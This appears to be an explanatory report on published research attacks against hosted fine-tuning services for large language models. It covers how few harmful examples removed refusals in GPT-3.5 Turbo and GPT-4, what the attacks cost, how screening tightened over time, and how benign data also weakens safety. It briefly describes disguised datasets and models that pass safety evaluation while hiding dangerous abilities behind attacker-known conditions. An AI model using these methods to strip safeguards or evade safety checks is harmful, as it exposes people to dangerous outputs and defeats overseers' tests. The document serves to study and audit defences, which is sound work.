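# Published attacks on commercial fine-tuning services as unofficial external audits

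## What is a hosted fine-tuning service, and when does an attack on one work as an audit?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell it as a hosted service for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The customer uploads examples, the provider (the company that runs the service) trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy over the internet. The provider keeps the copy's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Some providers sell fine-tuning of models that another company developed. Microsoft sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, and Amazon has sold fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude.

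Customers mostly use fine-tuning to get a particular style or format, or a small, cheap model that does one task well. But the design of these services also lets customers upload examples of a model helping with things the provider forbids. Between 2023 and 2025, university groups, nonprofits and one government institute did this on purpose and published the results. Some uploaded openly harmful data, in which the model visibly helps with a forbidden request. Others uploaded disguised data, built so that automatic checks would not recognise it. Nobody commissioned these studies as audits, but they are among the few outside records of which safeguards the services had.

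### One job, from upload to finished model

A fine-tuning job starts with a text file. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, each line holds one example, consisting of a user's message and the answer the customer wants the model to give. The file needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job, which runs for minutes or hours. When it finishes, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and uses it in requests in place of the standard model's name.

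The customer controls very little apart from the examples. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's service on GPT-3.5 Turbo for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), they could adjust only the number of passes through the data. Customers can now also set how many examples the model processes at a time and how strongly each step changes the weights. Microsoft offers the same three settings, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and trains by low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker using such a service therefore has to put the whole attack into the examples.

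The provider can see the uploaded file, the training run, the finished weights and every later request and answer, because they all pass through its own machines. But it may not keep all of it. In *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft promises not to store training data in connection with its safety checks and to retain only whether the finished model was judged deployable.

### Why further training can undo refusals

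Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. According to Qi and colleagues, the two most common methods are instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. Both leave their mark in the model's weights, and fine-tuning changes those same weights. Qi and colleagues write the procedure as a minimisation:

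$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the finished model and Δθ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m examples consists of a standing instruction s (the "system prompt"), a user's message u and a desired answer a. Training searches for the Δθ that makes the customer's answers as probable as possible. No term in the formula rewards the model for keeping its earlier refusals, so it keeps them only if Δθ happens to leave them intact.

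Qi and colleagues give several reasons why a model's safety training may not survive fine-tuning. Large networks can fit almost any data, even randomly labelled data, so a customer can in effect write examples into the weights. New training can also erase what a network learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Finally, being helpful is in tension with being harmless, because a model that has just had more practice in following instructions may follow harmful ones more readily too. This last reason applies even to customers with no bad intentions.

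In the 2023 experiments, ten openly harmful examples were enough to override many of the model's safeguards, and the model then helped with kinds of request nobody had trained it on. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, explains that fine-tuning had removed the restraint on behaviour the model already had, without adding any new behaviour. If that is right, the harm a customer can extract from a fine-tuned model depends mainly on what the underlying model can do, and a provider that offers fine-tuning of a stronger model takes a larger risk with the same safeguards.

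### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can stop a harmful job or limit its effects at five points, starting with deciding who gets access. For example, Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on graded answers, for OpenAI's GPT-5 by invitation only.

Data screening is an automatic check of the uploaded examples before training begins. Microsoft checks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the thresholds. OpenAI also screens files. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an academic reproduced the rejection message. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is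 an attempt to produce a model whose answers would violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI tolerated some violating examples. The academic was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, with some crude language in the examples, and had earlier run the same task on GPT-3.5 without trouble. This is only one person's report, but it illustrates how stricter screening can block legitimate customers.

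After training, the provider runs a post-training safety test to check how the new model behaves before the customer may use it. The safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts, threatening hate speech and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold, and if too many answers in one fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the new model and blocks the model if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate.

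These tests change over time. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini described resubmitting a dataset that had earlier passed, with the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed. A reply attributed the failure to a problem on OpenAI's side that an update had since fixed. The result of an attack study therefore applies to one service on one date, and a different outcome a few months later may reflect a deliberate new safeguard, a fault or an unannounced adjustment.

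Once a model is in use, an output filter can check both requests and answers, as Microsoft's does by default. When content exceeds the severity threshold for a category, the customer gets an error message instead of an answer. Customers can adjust these filter settings, unlike the thresholds for screening and testing. An output filter also makes experiments harder to interpret, because a researcher who sees a blocked answer learns something about the filter but nothing certain about the model.

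The last resort is account enforcement, in which the provider suspends the customer or withdraws the model. This is possible only because the customer never holds the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, can keep running a harmful version indefinitely. Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the misuse, usually because one of the other checks has flagged it.

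*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), a paper on defences, lists filtering the data, testing the fine-tuned model, and moderating it in use as three of these measures that are current practice. It focuses on customers who can get past all three with a dataset that looks innocuous and a model that behaves well under evaluation and reveals dangerous abilities only under conditions known to the attacker. The paper also mentions defences that alter the training itself, for instance by adding safety examples to the customer's data, which a provider could do without the customer knowing.

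### How the studies measure harm

Researchers test whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards by giving it the same set of forbidden requests before and after, and having people or another model judge the answers. Qi and colleagues drew 11 categories of prohibited use from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and had it score each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. The harmfulness rate was the share of requests whose answers scored 5. The team also had human raters check GPT-4's judgments.

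The comparison with the untuned model matters as much as the rate itself. A fair comparison uses the same system prompt for both models, because a model's answers depend on that prompt. In the study, untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had different levels of harmfulness under different system prompts. Qi and colleagues also set the models to give their most probable answer each time, which removes chance from the result but leaves out what a user might get by asking the same thing repeatedly.

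Harmfulness rates have limits that affect most comparisons between studies. A rate that counts only answers with the top harmfulness score leaves out less harmful ones. The judge scores whether an answer breaks the policy, and confident but useless instructions may break it as clearly as working ones. Two groups that use different requests, judges or definitions of compliance can report quite different rates for the same model. An increase in the rate after fine-tuning within one study is therefore firmer evidence than a difference in rates between two studies.

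### What makes an audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, found that algorithmic audits remain poorly defined, which makes it difficult to verify claims that a system has been audited. The survey distinguishes between first-, second- and third-party auditors. In general usage, a first-party auditor is the company itself, a second-party auditor is a contractor it hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider with no such tie, as in the attack studies.

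*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looked at how audits work in older fields, including finance, environmental protection and health, and found that arrangements differ a great deal. It concludes that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable for an algorithm unless policymakers also attend to the design of the institutions around those audits. Raji's proposals for the United States, as described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, include a national incident-reporting system, which would help decide what to audit first, and an independent board to certify auditors and set standards. The proposals are partly a response to how companies treat outsiders. Raji says that some companies have become adept at dodging them, and that some have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop them from gathering data.

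An unofficial audit is an outside test that produces evidence about a company's safeguards without a mandate, an agreed standard or privileged access. The attack studies share some important features with official audits. The researchers choose their own questions, and the provider does not pay them. They test the product that customers buy, and they publish their results so that others can check them.

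An attack can serve as an audit only if it targets a live service. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2 from downloaded weights. Both sets of results bear on whether fine-tuning weakens refusals, but only the GPT-3.5 Turbo results are evidence about a provider's safeguards, because no company was in a position to screen the Llama-2 training data or test the resulting model. Studies that imitate a hosted service on the researchers' own computers also provide no evidence about a provider's safeguards, however realistic the imitation.

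The studies lack most of the arrangements that Raji and colleagues consider essential. There is no common standard, and each group writes its own test. Qi and colleagues came closer to one by drawing their requests from OpenAI's usage policies, so that they measured the company against its own terms. No authority asked for the work. The researchers had an ordinary customer's access, which included error messages and answers but no logs or thresholds, so they could see that a job had gone through but not always which checks the service had run on it. OpenAI also had no obligation to respond to them. Qi and colleagues informed the company before publication and could say only that their findings "may be incorporated" into later improvements.

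An attack study works as an unofficial audit to the extent that it records what a named service did with a described kind of data at a known time. For someone who wants to know about safeguards, a note that the provider rejected the file, or accepted it and later blocked the model, can be more useful than a high harmfulness rate, even though the rate is more striking.

### What is on sale in late 2026

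Opportunities for such tests have narrowed since the studies appeared, most of all at OpenAI, the company that Qi and colleagues tested. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start jobs from 7 May 2026. The same restriction has applied since 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

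Existing fine-tuned models last only as long as their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Nobody can now repeat the 2023 experiments on the service and model that made them known.

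Microsoft is keeping several of the same models available for longer. Its mid-2026 schedule lets existing customers keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini until at least April 2027, and use the resulting models until October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which the schedule set for October 2026. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on the company's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) attributed the extension for the two GPT-4o models to their popularity, saying that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) through fine-tuned versions.

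Google has moved in the opposite direction. Its service used to be part of Vertex AI, which Google has turned into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Marks the End of the Model-Centric Era* on the blog of the reseller Cloudfresh. In the summer of 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced a preview of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash. After 19 November, Google made fine-tuning generally available for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

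Amazon's own Nova models, such as Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, are the only closed language models that customers can still fine-tune among those listed in *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, an undated page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The list also includes one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, in a single region. But that model became a "Legacy" model there on 10 March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and AWS allows no new fine-tuning jobs on Legacy models. Claude 3 Haiku left the region on 10 September. Meta's open-weight models on the list had also become Legacy or shut down by the end of September.

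Qi and colleagues needed a customer account and, for one of their attacks, less than $0.20. A research group starting today could not open the same kind of account at OpenAI, and on Microsoft's schedule it would be too late to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 there. Closing a service to new customers is the strictest form of access control, and it keeps out unofficial auditors along with other new customers.

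## What happened when researchers uploaded openly harmful data?

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023. In its launch announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, the company said it would screen training data with its Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text, and a system based on GPT-4. OpenAI did not state how much unsafe material a file could contain before it would reject the job.

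A file full of openly harmful examples is the easiest kind for such screening to catch. Over the next two years, several research teams uploaded files like this, and the outcome depended on when they uploaded them and which model they chose.

### October 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi and colleagues took their training examples from a public collection of red-teaming dialogues, in which people try to draw harmful answers from a model. They checked by hand that every example was harmful and reduced each one to a single request and a compliant answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 of these examples, with five passes through the data, and tested it on their 330 forbidden requests, none of which appeared in the training data.

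Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Using more examples had little more effect, with rates of 87.0% after 50 and 91.8% after 100. Changing the number of passes through the largest file also made little difference. The researchers ran the same attack on the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama-2, using their own hardware. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50 or 100. Training Llama-2 on ten examples took only five updates to its weights. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time made relatively superficial changes to a model.

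OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 examples, and as far as the researchers could tell, the examples triggered no other safeguard. To find out why, the researchers ran them through several classifiers. The Moderation API flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. Of two other tools for detecting toxic text, Perspective API flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and Detoxify flagged 6% of the requests and 27% of the answers. But GPT-4, acting as judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score.

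OpenAI had announced a GPT-4-based check two months earlier, so it evidently had a model that could recognise this material. Qi and colleagues guessed that the company had set its screening to flag only the clearest cases. From outside, they could not tell whether the threshold was lenient, the check looked for something else, or no check was running. Their own test of GPT-4 covered only harmful examples, so it does not show how many legitimate files an equally strict check would have rejected. The risk of rejecting legitimate files is the main reason a company might choose a lenient check.

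The team also tested whether a provider that had accepted a harmful file could make the tuned model safer by adding examples of the model refusing harmful requests. With 100 harmful examples in the file, adding ten refusal examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%. Adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%, which is still more than ten times the untuned model's rate. Screening was therefore the most important safeguard against this kind of data in October 2023, but it had blocked none of the data the team uploaded.

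### November 2023: GPT-4

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a more capable model would keep its refusals better after fine-tuning, as one might expect. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety training described above.) GPT-4 was then OpenAI's strongest model, and most customers could not yet fine-tune it. The researchers tested the service before its release as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, so their study was less of an outside test than that of Qi and colleagues, who used a service already on sale.

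The researchers wrote requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service, added others from a public collection, and used a weaker open-weight model without safety training to answer them. They discarded the answers that were not harmful and uploaded the remaining 340 examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted them.

Zhan and colleagues put 59 forbidden requests to GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning, and one of them labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to four requests (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. The four that the untuned model answered were for tax advice, an article promoting gambling, and emails promoting payday loans and a multi-level marketing scheme. The researchers considered all but the tax advice ambiguous under OpenAI's terms, so the untuned model had refused almost everything clearly forbidden.

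The 94.9% is not directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' 88.8%. Zhan and colleagues also counted answers that gave the information but advised against using it, whereas Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest score. Zhan and colleagues also used only 59 requests, so each one changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points. Neither point casts doubt on the increase from four harmful answers to 56, which is far too large to come from the scoring method.

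The fine-tuned model was also almost as capable as before. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, compared with 69.0% for untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 37% to 35%. The largest drop among the five benchmarks was three points, on the common-sense test WinoGrande. An attacker would therefore have had most of GPT-4's ability, even though a much weaker model had written the training answers. This fits the Stanford HAI brief's explanation that fine-tuning removes restraint and leaves the underlying abilities in place.

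The fine-tuned model still refused direct requests for information about making particular weapons, which were unlike its training examples. It complied only after several turns of preparatory conversation, while untuned GPT-4 kept refusing after the same turns. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened the model's refusals of these requests without removing them. The 94.9% rate describes single requests of roughly the kind the model had trained on.

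Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating the whole procedure would cost less than $245, most of it for writing the requests. They put training at about $63, assuming OpenAI would charge 30 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo had cost under 20 cents, but neither amount would deter a serious attacker.

### December 2023: one dataset, two outcomes

A month later, OpenAI was rejecting openly harmful files, at least for GPT-4. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), most of them from the nonprofit research institute FAR AI, selected examples with unsafe answers from a public safety dataset and made one file of ten and another of 100. OpenAI accepted both files for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but rejected both for GPT-4.

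This is the best evidence that OpenAI's screening differed by model. The same team submitted the same data to the same company for both models, so little else could explain the difference. The team also resubmitted two datasets that Chen and colleagues had earlier used to train GPT-3.5 to disclose people's email addresses, and OpenAI blocked them for GPT-4. That result is weaker evidence on its own, because OpenAI might have tightened screening for all its models in the meantime.

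Four months after OpenAI announced its screening for GPT-3.5 Turbo, customers could still train that model on files that OpenAI's own system rejected for GPT-4. The difference makes commercial sense, since GPT-4 was more capable and could do more harm without its refusals.

Pelrine and colleagues also resubmitted Zhan and colleagues' 340 examples, found that OpenAI now flagged and blocked them, and concluded that it had removed that vulnerability. But Zhan and colleagues reported that OpenAI still accepted their training examples when they ran their own retest, although it had added safeguards after hearing from them and now filtered some harmful prompts.

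The two reports are compatible if the rerun came first and OpenAI tightened its screening again before Pelrine and colleagues tried. Zhan and colleagues give no date for the rerun, so this is only the simplest explanation. Their OpenAI account, which they had received for red-teaming, may also have been subject to different checks. If the rerun came second, the screening was erratic, as some customers have complained.

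### Why GPT-3.5 looked so harmful before fine-tuning

Pelrine and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 need some care. Their main table gives the untuned model a harmfulness rate of 63.7%, while Qi and colleagues measured 1.8% using the scoring method that Pelrine and colleagues later adopted.

Most of the difference comes from the wording of the test. Pelrine and colleagues used 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, and added text to each one that encouraged the model to comply. Untuned GPT-4 complied with 0.8% of these requests, but untuned GPT-3.5 complied often. In an appendix, they repeated the test without the added text, and the rate for untuned GPT-3.5 fell to 12.7%.

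| Test of GPT-3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine and colleagues, with added text | 63.7% | 89.6% | 91.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, request alone | 12.7% | 59.4% | 76.7% |
| Qi and colleagues | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Ten examples raised the rate of harmful answers by 87 percentage points in Qi and colleagues' experiment but by only 26 in Pelrine and colleagues' main test, although the final rates were almost the same. The rate in Pelrine and colleagues' main test could have risen by at most 36 points, because the model would have given many of the harmful answers without any fine-tuning. The version without the added text better measures the effect of fine-tuning. In that version, ten examples added 47 points and 100 added 64.

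These increases are still smaller than the ones Qi and colleagues found. The two teams used different training examples, test requests and system prompts, and the published results do not show which of these differences mattered most. In both studies, OpenAI accepted openly harmful data for GPT-3.5 and the model refused much less afterwards, but the second study does not independently confirm the figure of "about 90% after ten examples".

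There is no comparable figure for GPT-4 because OpenAI rejected the files, leaving no fine-tuned model to test. Pelrine and colleagues' results therefore do not show that GPT-4 had become any more resistant to openly harmful data. The researchers did get other harmful material past the screening by disguising it.

### 2024 and 2025: rejected files

After 2023, researchers mostly uploaded openly harmful data as a control, to show that the screening worked before showing how to get around it. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) submitted an undisguised version of their harmful dataset for GPT-4. OpenAI's system flagged 99% of it and rejected the job. The team, from Berkeley and MIT, had early access through OpenAI's red-teaming programme while the company restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted commercial partners. They considered the earlier attacks largely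 solvable, because they thought a provider could block them fairly easily, with little effect on legitimate customers, by combining screening with safety examples, a test of the finished model and output filters.

In October 2023, by contrast, the screening flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 examples. Part of the difference may be that Halawi and colleagues' examples were more blatant. Similar doubts apply to the Moderation API, which flagged about a fifth of Qi and colleagues' harmful answers in 2023 and 90% of the openly harmful dataset in *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Either the classifier had improved or the later examples were easier to recognise, and quite possibly both.

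In their results table, Kazdan and colleagues list the attack with openly harmful data as "Blocked" for GPT-4o, with a success rate of zero. The zero means only that OpenAI trained no model. The entry is also uncertain, because the researchers write elsewhere that they did not test other groups' attacks on commercial models due to the cost, yet the same table gives GPT-4o results for several of those attacks. The blocked run agrees with what Halawi and colleagues found, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

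The same table includes a version of another attack from Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, one that contained no openly harmful text. In 2023 that attack raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Kazdan and colleagues report a rate of 1.3% on GPT-4o, compared with 8.6% for the untuned model. The file evidently passed screening, so something later in the process must have kept the rate down. Kazdan's team suspects that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than standard ones. GPT-4o may also have been harder to change in this way, and the team's training data differed from the original.

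Kazdan and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on openly harmful data without screening it. The share of forbidden requests the model fulfilled rose from 8.7% to 96%. Openly harmful data was still as destructive to a model trained on it as in 2023. OpenAI's service had become safer because it kept such data out, and there is no sign in these studies that the models themselves had become resistant to it.

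*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest retest. The team, again mostly from FAR AI, included two researchers from the December 2023 study. They wrote that moderation had "advanced significantly" and that the attacks of Qi and colleagues and of Pelrine and colleagues no longer worked against current systems. They do not list which datasets they resubmitted, for which models, or at what stage each attempt failed. Their statement is still some evidence, because two of them had carried out some of those attacks and had no obvious reason to play down their own findings. Their new experiments succeeded with harmful examples from the dataset that Pelrine and colleagues had used, but at OpenAI the team had to disguise them. Amazon's service also screened training data, while Google's Vertex AI did not.

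### The customers' side

Customers noticed the stricter screening too. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a second customer reported that OpenAI now rejected their data for training a model to recognise content that needs moderating, and that there had been "zero issues with 3.5 turbo". Such data has to contain offensive text. The customer's report matches the difference between models that Pelrine and colleagues found, though the two attempts probably took place at different times.

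In another thread, *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer complained that OpenAI was blocking nearly all of their jobs, although all of the data had gone through in earlier ones. The customer interpreted this as unreliable screening, but they would have seen the same thing if OpenAI had tightened its screening.

In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer reported that OpenAI rejected a training file even after they had removed every example the Moderation API flagged. The customer in the earlier thread had the same experience, but had also managed to train on some examples that the API did flag. OpenAI's screening evidently used more than the public classifier, as the 2023 announcement had indicated. These are unverified complaints from a few people, and customers whose jobs run smoothly rarely post about it. None of the attack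 studies measured how often the stricter screening blocked legitimate files.

The complaints are also evidence about how many flagged examples it took for OpenAI to reject a file. According to Halawi and colleagues, one was enough, but the rejection message that customers received refers to "too many examples". Kazdan and colleagues' results fit the message better, since the Moderation API flagged part of an ordinary, harmless dataset and OpenAI still trained GPT-4o on it. Either rule would lead to a rejection when the system flags 99% of a file, as it did for Halawi and colleagues.

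### How well the record supports an improvement

The table below lists the results for openly harmful data at OpenAI in order of publication. Where there was a model to test, the last column gives its harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Published | Study | Model | Outcome of the upload | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accepted | 1.8% to 88.8% (10 examples) |
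| November 2023 | Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | Accepted | 6.8% to 94.9% (340 examples) |
| December 2023 | Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Accepted | 12.7% to 59.4% (10 examples, request alone) |
| December 2023 | Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rejected, including Zhan and colleagues' dataset | None |
| 2024 | Halawi and colleagues | GPT-4 | Rejected, 99% flagged | None |
| 2025 | Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Blocked | None |
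| July 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | Not specified | 2023 attacks no longer effective | None given |

The evidence that screening improved comes mainly from the fourth column, because a rejected job means the same thing whoever submits it, while harmfulness rates from different studies are hard to compare. The strongest evidence is Zhan and colleagues' dataset, which OpenAI accepted for GPT-4 but, by December 2023, rejected for the same model. The data had not changed, so the screening must have, or at least the version of it that the two teams encountered. Later rejections of other datasets on newer models show that the block on openly harmful data was not an isolated case, and Murphy and colleagues' retest suggests that it came to cover the other 2023 attacks as well.

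It is less clear when the screening began. OpenAI had announced it before any of these studies appeared, so the company may have been running a check in October 2023 that was too lenient to catch anything. The studies show only when screening began to stop openly harmful files, which for GPT-4 was around the end of 2023. At that time, OpenAI was preparing to offer GPT-4 fine-tuning more widely and had just heard from two research groups, but the published results don't show how much either one influenced the change.

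As of December 2023, OpenAI still accepted openly harmful files for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the later studies reports submitting such data for that model, so it is unclear whether or when OpenAI extended the stricter screening to it.

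## Can harmless data weaken a model that passed screening?

By December 2023, OpenAI was rejecting openly harmful files for GPT-4. This kind of screening looks for harmful content in the examples, so it protects a model only if the damage comes from harmful content. Several studies tested whether harmless data, meaning ordinary examples with no harmful content or purpose, can also do damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that such examples can escape detection entirely. If they weaken a model's refusals, a provider that relies on screening alone will miss the problem however good its classifier is.

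Customers who mean no harm are affected too. Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. If it doesn't, the students may get harmful answers, and it is unclear who would be liable.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and two ordinary datasets

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. After a single pass through each dataset, they tested the model on their 330 forbidden requests. They did the same with Llama-2 on their own hardware for comparison.

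| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The increases are much smaller than those from openly harmful data, where ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%. But OpenAI trained these models and let the researchers use them, so no check stopped a model that fully complied with almost a third of the forbidden requests.

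The damage varied by topic. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weak points in both models, whichever harmless dataset was used. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety training may have covered these topics less well, or that the cause lies in the text the models were first trained on.

On Alpaca, changing the model more at each training step and using smaller batches of examples also generally led to more harmful answers. Customers can now adjust both settings, so they could make the problem worse by accident. Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might deliberately search for the harmless datasets that do the most damage, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) names GPT-4o as a possible target.

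### GPT-4: 100 examples did more than 1,000

Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on several harmless datasets, all of which passed OpenAI's screening. One contained 100 safe answers from the public safety dataset that had also supplied their openly harmful examples. Training on it raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training on 1,000 Alpaca examples raised the rate only to 1.3%, an increase from about four of the 520 test requests to about seven.

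These figures come from the team's main test, with its added encouraging text. The results for the requests alone were lower.

| Data used to fine-tune GPT-4 | With added text | Request alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 Alpaca examples | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 100 safe answers | 71.2% | 37.3% |
| Two harmless datasets in succession | 80.8% | 3.5% |

The added text made almost no difference to untuned GPT-4, so it cannot by itself explain the 71.2%. The fine-tuned model complied with about 37% of forbidden requests when they were made plainly and about 71% when the text was added. The model in the last row is harder to test for safety, because it refused nearly every plain request but complied with most of the same requests when they included the encouraging text.

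The 100 safe answers may have done so much damage because some of them responded to provocative questions. In one published example, the user asks whether an ethnic group is uncivilised and the answer rejects the idea. A model could learn from such examples to answer sensitive questions it would otherwise decline, although the experiment did not isolate this effect.

A much larger comparison on open-weight models supports the view that the choice of harmless data matters. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model fulfilled rose by at least ten percentage points. In the main experiment, which ran each of seven models three times on each dataset, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21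 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusal. But the mathematics problems raised the share of harmful requests that one model fulfilled by 23 to 35 points, so a customer with a narrow task can't assume that fine-tuning is safe.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened all seven of these models but had barely affected GPT-4, which suggests that the effect depends on the model as well as the data. Changing only the random seed also typically shifted results by about five points, and sometimes by as much as 26. One fine-tuning run on a commercial service therefore gives only a rough estimate of what the next customer would get.

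### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues thought catastrophic forgetting might be the cause. If so, reminding the model to refuse should help. When they added 250 refusal examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the starting rate. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that a small number of well-chosen safety examples can preserve much of a model's safety. But practice in refusing would probably help whatever the cause, so these results are weak evidence for forgetting.

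Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to make this distinction using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to each fine-tuned version. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) also found that the two kinds of request remained clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, and attributed the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply. Evidently, the models still distinguished the two but had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

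Another explanation is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to forbidden requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made it start each answer with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they instead gave models with safety training the opening words of a harmful answer, the models continued it more than half the time once the opening was long enough.

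The training formula shows why fine-tuning might change these first words most. The quantity that training reduces for each example is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\log p(a \mid s,u)=\sum_t -\log p(a_t \mid s,u,a_{<t})$$

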